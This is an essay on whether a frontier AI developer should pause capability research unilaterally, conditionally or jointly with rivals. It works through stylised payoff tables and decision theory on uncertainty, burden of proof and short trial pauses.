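Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied to Alexander on 3 November. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objected that SURA is a weak version of a unilateral pause, and said that Alexander admits this himself deep in his post. Irving's own version works like this:

1. A frontier company announces that it has stopped capability research. This may cover only frontier training runs, or small capability experiments as well.
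2. The company defines the pause to suit its existing teams and projects. It offers to adapt the definition with other companies and countries over time.
3. It moves staff to alignment and product work and doesn't simply dismiss them.
4. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

If nobody follows, the company loses part of its lead but keeps its staff and something to sell. It could then go back to Plan C, so Alexander's argument against leaving the race permanently doesn't rule out this kind of pause.

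How much a pause improves safety depends a good deal on how the company divides its staff. In Gan's simulations of a race that ends when the first developer finishes, a pause spent on safety research reduced the risk far more than one spent serving customers. Product work makes the pause easier to afford, but a company that moved nearly everyone to products would lose its lead for little gain in safety.

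A company that defines its own pause can start sooner because it doesn't have to negotiate. But its rivals may not be able to tell what it has stopped, and if the definition is vague, they have little to match.

Irving also disputed the idea that companies would agree more easily to pause if others did than to pause outright, even though a company willing to stop whatever happens should also be willing to stop when everyone else does. He points out that a conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond. He thinks companies seldom act on such evidence.

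If a company promises to stop once its rivals do, someone has to decide whether the rivals have stopped. One rival might announce a pause but continue small experiments, another might postpone a training run for six weeks for its own reasons, and a third might say nothing. The company stands to lose billions if the answer is yes. A company that pauses outright only has to decide what to do with its own training runs.

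Irving is right about a promise that binds the company, but a vague promise is easy to get. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused, he answered "I think so", according to a transcript that the podcaster Liron Shapira published in *Special Report*. A policy lead at Google DeepMind later responded with a mocking meme to another person's support for a coordinated slowdown, which made Shapira wonder whether Hassabis spoke for the company.

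In March a group called StopTheRace.ai planned a protest to ask other companies for the same promise. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) reported that Anthropic had expressed interest but had not explicitly committed to it in its new safety policy. Alexander thought the request was reasonable but expected the protest mainly to raise awareness, because he considered a pause by every company very unlikely.

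Ambiguous evidence can still be a problem in Irving's version, because the company must decide whether its rivals have paused too. But if it can't tell and resumes training, it has at least paused for a while, whereas a company that has only promised to follow others may never pause.

### Elections, wars and militias

The day before Irving's reply, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker had sided with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argued that companies can reduce the risk by monitoring their models more closely or delaying when something looks dangerous, but can do this only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, he said, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

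Decker's argument supports keeping a lead until it is most useful, so its implications for a pause now depend largely on when that is. He also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. If he is right, a pause now would prevent little immediate danger, but a company that lost a few months of its lead by pausing would also have time to regain it.

On 28 November, Buterin published a moral objection. Alexander had once argued that people should settle disputes with methods that favour whoever is right, such as careful debate, because violence and rhetoric work equally well for people who are wrong. Buterin puts racing to build AI first in the same category as violence and rhetoric. An American nationalist and a careful safety researcher can each decide that they are the good side and should speed up, with much the same results. He wants people to behave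 in ways that would make the world better if everyone behaved that way.

Alexander replied that he had repeatedly said he preferred agreement. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) quotes the passage in which he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most careful companies second. But if attempts at agreement fail, he doesn't think people should press the better side to surrender. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't ask them to withdraw from an election. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender. And he doesn't think a country should give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

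These comparisons suit a permanent exit better than Irving's pause. A country that stops building new warheads for three months still has its old ones, just as a company that pauses training still has its existing models. The comparisons also leave out the danger from the better side's own AI work, which has no close parallel in Ukraine's case because its army is unlikely to destroy the country by accident.

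Pace's comparisons reintroduce that danger. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens takes up arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. Most people would say it should arrest the militia, but Pace removes the difficulty Alexander is worried about by assuming the cartels have already failed. It is harder to decide whether to disarm the militia while the cartels are still arming and the government can't stop them.

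### Four kinds of pause

How a rival responds may depend on what it expects the company to do next. Take one rival over two years, and suppose each month is worth 4 to it if it works while the company has stopped, 3 if both have stopped, 1 if both work, and 0 if it stops alone. The numbers are invented, but they describe a rival that would prefer a joint pause to a race and would like best to run ahead alone. Its average monthly value is:

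| What the company does | Rival carries on | Rival stops too |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the race permanently | 4 | 3 |
| Pauses for three months, whatever happens | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| Pauses, but resumes after three months unless the rival has stopped | 1.38 | 3 |
| Promises to pause once the rival does | 1 | 3 if the company keeps its promise |

A company gives up the most by leaving permanently, because it loses the income from future models and eventually the computing power it needs to study the most advanced systems. Nobody would suspect it of seeking publicity, so governments would take its warning unusually seriously. But the rival has no reason to follow, because the company will stay out either way. If the warning fails too, the company has little influence left over other developers.

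A fixed-term pause sets a developer back less, but again gives the rival no extra reward for joining. The LessWrong post proposed that Anthropic stop for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify the pause and ask other companies to join. It predicted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would face enormous pressure to follow, and that Meta, xAI and Chinese companies couldn't catch up much in that time.

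The author pointed to Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold its Mythos model, which had alarmed governments and led the head of Germany's information security agency to call for a national AI safety institute. A commenter replied that Mythos involved a specific, easily understood danger, and that outsiders might take Anthropic's next warning less seriously if it paused over a vaguer fear and restarted after making little progress. Another commenter feared that a company could use this tactic only once.

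A pause that ends unless the rival matches it gives the rival a reason to stop too, because that is the only way to keep the company out of the race. It also limits the company's losses if nobody follows. However, the rival does slightly better by working for nearly three months and stopping just before the deadline, which raises its average to about 3.1, so a short deadline is better than a long one. The pause could fail if a rival only pretends to stop or if one of several rivals refuses. It is also a weaker signal than an exit, since everyone knows the company is prepared to resume.

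A company that promises to pause once others do gives up almost nothing until someone else pauses, so the promise reveals little about how worried the company is. Tech Trenches dismissed a pledge of this kind from Anthropic as one "that never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. In the example, a rival that had to stay paused for the full two years would gain by pausing first only if it thought the chance of the company keeping its promise was more than one third.

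Better tools for checking what developers are doing would help most with this last design, because the promise could then specify a measurement that triggers the pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi reproduces an appeal in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to support work on such tools. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

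None of the four designs would persuade a rival that would rather race than join a mutual pause. A company might still slow such a rival by giving it less to copy.

### How much rivals depend on the leader

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate how much Chinese developers gain by following American ones. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. They also adopt methods that others have tested and can buy training data and exercises more cheaply a few months later.

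Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, by public release dates. American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies seem to make up about half of that by learning from American models. If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months for new models to learn from, so the gap between the best models might hardly change. Limits on computing power or research would shrink America's lead, though probably not eliminate it.

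These estimates support a national slowdown more than a pause by one company. If Anthropic stopped alone, a Chinese developer could still learn from OpenAI and Google. The effect of a pause also depends on how much copying companies already prevent. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards last, Chinese companies would lose less from a pause, but they would also fall further behind if there were no pause.

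### Predictions and events

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's November announcement by calling for shared standards rather than matching the delay. This is some evidence against the LessWrong author's hope that other companies would feel forced to follow. But it isn't a fair test, because the pause the author proposed was about twice as long as Anthropic's delay, covered all capability work and included outside verification. The author also doubted that a pause would hurt Anthropic's share sale, and Anthropic did raise a record sum after disclosing its delay.

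OpenAI's pause is some evidence against the prediction that a company that pauses will fall behind. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September but had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that the model matched Anthropic's newest Fable model on one index of capabilities and was three points behind it on another. So a company can pause for a few weeks and stay at the frontier, although OpenAI might have been further ahead if it had not paused.

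Belrose's prediction about alignment research remains untested, since neither company stopped long enough to see whether its safety researchers ran out of useful things to study. Hassabis's answer is also untested, because every other company and country would have to pause first. Nobody yet knows whether the late pause in Plan C would work, and by the time the leading companies have to agree on one, they may have only a few months to try anything else.

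## A developer who cannot tell whether pausing helps: the burden of proof

Some boards will have to decide whether to pause before researchers know how rivals respond to a pause. Suppose a frontier developer's board is voting on whether to stop training for three months. It would gladly stop if every developer did, but its rivals have promised nothing. The staff estimate that the total risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the company carries on. They think a pause would reduce this to 13 per cent if rivals took little notice, and raise it to 17 per cent if rivals used the time to get ahead. Neither the board nor its staff can tell which response is more likely.

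### Ng's third best

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng devised his theory of the third best for decisions like this and set it out in *Towards a Theory of Third-Best*, first published in 1977. He advises following the first-best rule under "informational poverty", when we don't know, even as a matter of probability, whether the second best lies above or below the first best. Under "informational scarcity", we have some idea of the direction and distance, and should adjust the rule accordingly. The board's first-best rule is to pause for three months.

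Ng bases this on the assumption that each further step away from the best level does more harm than the last. If the best level is equally likely to have moved up or down, a departure from the first-best rule does more harm when it goes the wrong way than good when it goes the right way. His conclusion may look like the fallacy of approximation, but he reaches it for a different reason.

In the simplest version, let r be the amount of restraint, with r = 1 for the three-month pause and r = 0 for none. Because rivals aren't pausing, the best level for this company is 1 + e, where e is unknown. Suppose the loss from choosing r is the square of its distance from the best level. If e has an average of m and a variance of v, the average loss is

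(r − 1 − m)² + v.

The board can't do anything about v, which measures how widely e varies, so it should choose r = 1 + m. If e averages zero, that means the full three months. For example, suppose the best pause is equally likely to be six weeks (0.5) or four and a half months (1.5):

| Restraint chosen | Loss if 0.5 is best | Loss if 1.5 is best | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
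| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If e averages −0.2 instead, the best choice is 0.8, or about ten weeks. The board needs to know only the direction and size of its average error, not how uncertain it is.

### Applying it to a race

In a race, e probably doesn't average zero. Rivals can take advantage of a lone pause but not of a joint one, which suggests that the best lone pause is shorter than the best joint pause. But careless rivals also make the company's safety research more valuable, which is a reason for a longer pause. In the earlier example of two developers, moving a few staff to safeguards did better than a long wait. If that example is representative, the errors lean towards less restraint. The board would then be in informational scarcity, and Ng's advice would be to shorten the pause by an amount the board has to guess.

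Shortening the pause is sensible only if losses grow smoothly with distance from the best level. Suppose the company is six weeks ahead, and its security project takes three months and protects nothing until it is finished. A six-week pause would use up the lead without protecting anything, and might leave total risk at 16 per cent. That is worse than carrying on, which gives 15 per cent, and worse than the full three-month pause, which also gives 15 per cent on average if its two possible results are equally likely.

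Lipsey pointed out that Ng's assumption can't hold at every distance from the best tax rate. If each increase in a tax did more harm than the last, a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce a whole country's welfare to zero. In fact people would stop buying peanuts, and the harm would stop growing. In his example of a permanent 10 per cent tax on one good, the assumption fails only when the tax on the other reaches about 94 per cent, far above the best rate of 4.6 per cent. A company with a short lead could reach the equivalent point within weeks of pausing, because further delay does little more harm once the company is no longer competitive.

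Lipsey also thinks that Ng's reasoning supports keeping things as they are. Ng imagines an economy that is at the first best until something goes wrong in one part, and asks whether the other parts should change. Real policymakers don't start from the first best. If they can't tell which way to move, a small step is as likely to be wrong as right, and on Ng's assumption a wrong step loses more than a right one gains, so they should stay where they are. The board's company is training at full speed, so on this view it should carry on.

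The formula for the average loss shows where the two economists disagree. Ng centres his guesses about the best level on the first best, and Lipsey centres his on current practice. The board's ignorance gives it no reason to prefer either. Two assumptions that both look neutral can give different averages. If the board treats every pause length from zero to twelve months as equally likely to be best, the average is six months. If it gives a one-half chance to no pause at all and spreads the rest evenly over the same range, the average is three. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, illustrates the difficulty with a book about to be taken from a shelf. If you know only that each cover has a single colour, the chance of a red one seems to be a half when you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but much less when you list every colour.

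Ng (2017) defended his theory in *Theory of Third Best*. In a passage quoted in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, he complained that economics would be no use to policymakers if it told them to keep the status quo, whatever it was. Lipsey answered that his advice is only for people who don't know which way to move. With a smoking factory, we know we want less smoke, so the advice doesn't apply.

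The board knows more than Lipsey's uninformed policymaker, since it can be fairly confident that the security work would make its own model safer. It is ignorant mainly about its rivals. Lipsey's practical reason for leaving a market alone, that officials can spend their time on markets they understand better, doesn't apply to the board. For an AI developer, "staying put" could mean keeping up its present pace, which involves building models unlike any it has built before, or pausing and keeping the models it already has.

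### Who has to show what

Ng and Lipsey are in effect arguing about the burden of proof, which decides who wins when the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

A rule that puts the burden of proof on the company could endanger the strangers it is meant to protect, because this pause might raise the total risk to 17 per cent. Many people would favour such a rule because the company's model endangers strangers who never agreed to the risk. Drug companies likewise have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, but withholding a drug seldom makes other companies' drugs more dangerous.

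Supporters of the rule can reply that it doesn't require certainty. A company can carry on if it presents good evidence that rivals would exploit its pause. And if governments put the same burden on every developer, rivals would have little chance to exploit anyone's pause. This reply works better for a law than for a board that can bind only itself. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the rule requires this board to pause, even though pausing could easily do harm. A company in Karnofsky's "grey zone", unable to show that its risks are either low or high, might stay paused for years.

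Other people would put the burden on whoever proposes the pause. A pause would certainly delay the company, and patients might wait longer for treatments that its models could help find, while the reduction in risk is speculative. Anthropic moved in this direction when it made its strictest safeguards depend on evidence about its competitors. But outsiders can't see the company's unreleased models or its rivals' schedules. The most useful data would also come from actual pauses, which this rule discourages until the data exist. The rule's defenders could say that people who want a three-month pause should start by asking for the company's data or a short trial. That is fair, provided the company has to grant one of these requests.

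The board could also ignore both presumptions and choose the option with the lower expected risk. Let p be the probability that the pause would help. If it would lower the risk by G points when it helps and raise it by L points when it doesn't, pausing is better when

p > L/(G + L).

If G and L are both 2, p has to be above 50 per cent. If the pause could lower the risk by 3 points but raise it by only 1, p has to be above only 25 per cent. A director who wants to be 95 per cent sure before pausing implies that the possible harm is 19 times as large as the possible benefit. Counting the money and time lost would raise the threshold. If the board thought those losses were as bad as 0.2 points of risk, p would have to be above 55 per cent when G and L are both 2.

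*Effective altruism despite the second-best challenge* (Ng, 2020) applies a similar approach to charity. Ng thinks people can raise expected welfare by working on serious failures that nobody has corrected, and should count indirect effects if they have the information. The board's main uncertainty is the indirect effect on rivals, so it can't ignore that effect.

The value of p may be made up. If the head of research says 45 per cent and the head of security says 55, the result depends on whom the board asks. But any vote implies some view about p, and other people can at least dispute a written number. For a board acting alone, comparing expected risks seems better than either presumption, because neither side can win merely by pointing out how little is known, but the estimates must come from people who have no strong preference about the answer.

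### Too uncertain to guide the vote

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can give such a number. James Lenman argued in 2000 that we can't predict most of the consequences of what we do, so consequences can't be what makes acts right or wrong. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout sets out one of his arguments. If right and wrong depended entirely on consequences, we would have almost no idea whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, since his actions changed who was born afterwards and everything those people did. But we know he acted wrongly, so right and wrong must depend on something else.

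Greaves accepts that even small acts have enormous effects. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and what those children do matters far more than the help. We can't expect the actual effects to cancel out, because the sum of many independent effects tends to move further from zero as their number grows. But for every story in which helping her leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. These possibilities cancel when we calculate expected value, so the foreseeable benefit to the old lady determines which act is better.

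This answer relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that we have no reason to distinguish. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues that we need the principle to reason about what to do, even though we can't defend it independently. If Greaves is right, the board can ignore the chance that its pause will change who gets born.

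A developer can't ignore its rivals in the same way. Greaves calls our cluelessness "complex" when we have some reasons to expect substantially better long-term results from one option, other reasons to expect them from the alternative, and no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but saving lives also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad.

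*From cluelessness to clarity with a different question* describes how Anthony DiGiovanni applies this idea to pausing AI. A pause gives safety researchers and governments time to prepare. But reckless developers may not join it, and unreleased work may pile up and arrive all at once, leaving less time to handle it carefully. These considerations aren't symmetric, so we can't cancel one against another. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks.

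Suppose the directors will say only that p is somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent. The pause then changes expected risk by anything from +0.8 to −0.8 points. Greaves considers three rules for such cases:

- An option is permissible unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range. Both pausing and carrying on are then permissible.
- An option is permissible only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range. Neither is then permissible.
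- When the probabilities disagree, there is no definite answer to whether an option is permissible.

Greaves thinks the last rule best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) finds the first rule plausible and argues that it conflicts with many priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. The board still doesn't know how to vote under any of the three rules.

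Greaves herself objects that decisions about going to war, having children or taking a job can have the same structure, yet most people make them without feeling paralysed. A defender of cluelessness could reply that we may be too relaxed about some of those decisions. The board still has to choose, and cluelessness about the results is no more a reason to train than to pause. If both are permissible as far as consequences go, the board can decide on other grounds, such as a duty not to endanger people without their consent.

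Two other replies try to recover some guidance from consequences. *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown's answer to Lenman, argues that some patterns of action tend to turn out better and that we can follow those. Finishing security work before building a stronger model may be one, though a race is the kind of situation in which a good habit might backfire. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops the common-sense idea that we should set aside the consequences we are clueless about. If the board set aside its rivals' response, it would pause, since it expects the pause to make its own model safer. But the board knows something about its rivals, so it may not be justified in setting aside their response, which could be large enough to reverse the benefit.

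### The company's interest in the answer

The company would benefit if the board concluded that pausing does harm, because it could keep training and consider that the responsible choice. Its staff also have most of the evidence. They may believe everything they tell the board, but outsiders should still give their claims less weight.

Suppose the staff's jobs and shares make them readier to believe that a pause does harm. They would report harm 95 per cent of the time if a pause does harm, and 60 per cent of the time if it helps. For someone who starts with even odds, a report of harm from the staff raises the probability of harm only to 61 per cent. The same report from an independent reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time would raise it to 80 per cent. If the staff reported that a pause would help, against their own interest, the probability that it would help would rise to 89 per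 cent. Reports from other people with an interest in the answer need the same kind of adjustment. A competitor who urges the company to stop has a commercial motive, and a campaigner may have a reputation to defend.

Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the court. Even if neither side starts with the presumption in its favour, it can be reasonable to require the company to produce the evidence, because it knows how secure its models are, what its researchers could do with three months and how many customers left after earlier delays. If the company says its data support carrying on but keeps them secret, outsiders may reasonably suspect that the data don't support it. The company may only be protecting trade secrets, but confidential outside review would largely address that concern.

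Reviewers would also need access to rival developers, which no single company's board can grant, and protection from the company they review. A reviewer who expects to lose the contract after an unwelcome report has much the same incentives as the company's staff.

The board should also write down, before the reviewers report, what would change its decision. It might say that it will pause if the reviewers estimate the company's lead at more than two months and expect the security work to halve the chance of theft, and that it will resume early if a rival brings forward a major training run. This makes it harder to raise the standard once the results are in. A board that can't say what evidence would persuade it to pause isn't relying on evidence, and neither is a campaigner who can't say what would justify carrying on.

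If the conditions are public, a rival could try to meet them to make the company resume, or avoid meeting them to keep it paused. The board could disclose the most easily manipulated details only to the reviewers. It may have to depart from its conditions if something unexpected happens, but it should then publish its reasons.

### A two-week trial

The board could pause for two weeks, see what happens and then vote on the rest of the three months. The trial is useful only if its result could change that vote.

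Suppose the full pause is equally likely to lower total risk by 2 points or to raise it by 2. Either choice then has an expected benefit of zero. If the trial points the right way 70 per cent of the time, and the board follows it, the expected benefit is

0.5 × 0.7 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 points.

The trial is worthwhile even if running it adds 0.1 points to the risk. The table shows how its value changes with the board's starting view and with what the trial can reveal.

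| Chance that the full pause helps | What the trial reveals | Value before the trial's cost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The truth, always | 1.0 |
| 50% | The truth 70% of the time | 0.4 |
| 50% | The truth 55% of the time | 0.1 |
| 20% | The truth 70% of the time | 0 |
| 20% | Certain proof, in half of the cases where the pause helps | 0.2 |

A board that is already 80 per cent sure that pausing does harm learns nothing useful from a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. A favourable result would raise its estimate of the chance that pausing helps from 20 to only 37 per cent, so it would still continue development. The board could still benefit from a trial that occasionally gave conclusive evidence, such as a rival's public and verifiable decision to join the pause.

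*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues that, on a natural way of measuring information, each additional amount is worth less than the one before. That would favour small trials if information arrived steadily, but any response from rivals might take a few more weeks to appear. Two weeks would probably reveal little about them. The board would learn more about its own company, including how quickly the security work goes when researchers have time for it and whether engineers start to leave.

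More information can increase uncertainty. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that when people think in ranges of probability, new evidence can widen the range. After two weeks, the directors might be less sure than before, perhaps because one rival slowed down and another hired the engineers who left.

A short pause isn't completely reversible either. The company can restart training, but it can't recover the two weeks and may not get back the people it lost. A series of trials, each too short to show anything, could set the company back as much as the full pause and achieve less. The directors therefore need to agree before the trial starts on what would count as a favourable result and what they will do if the result is unclear. Otherwise each of them can interpret an unclear result as support for the view they already held.
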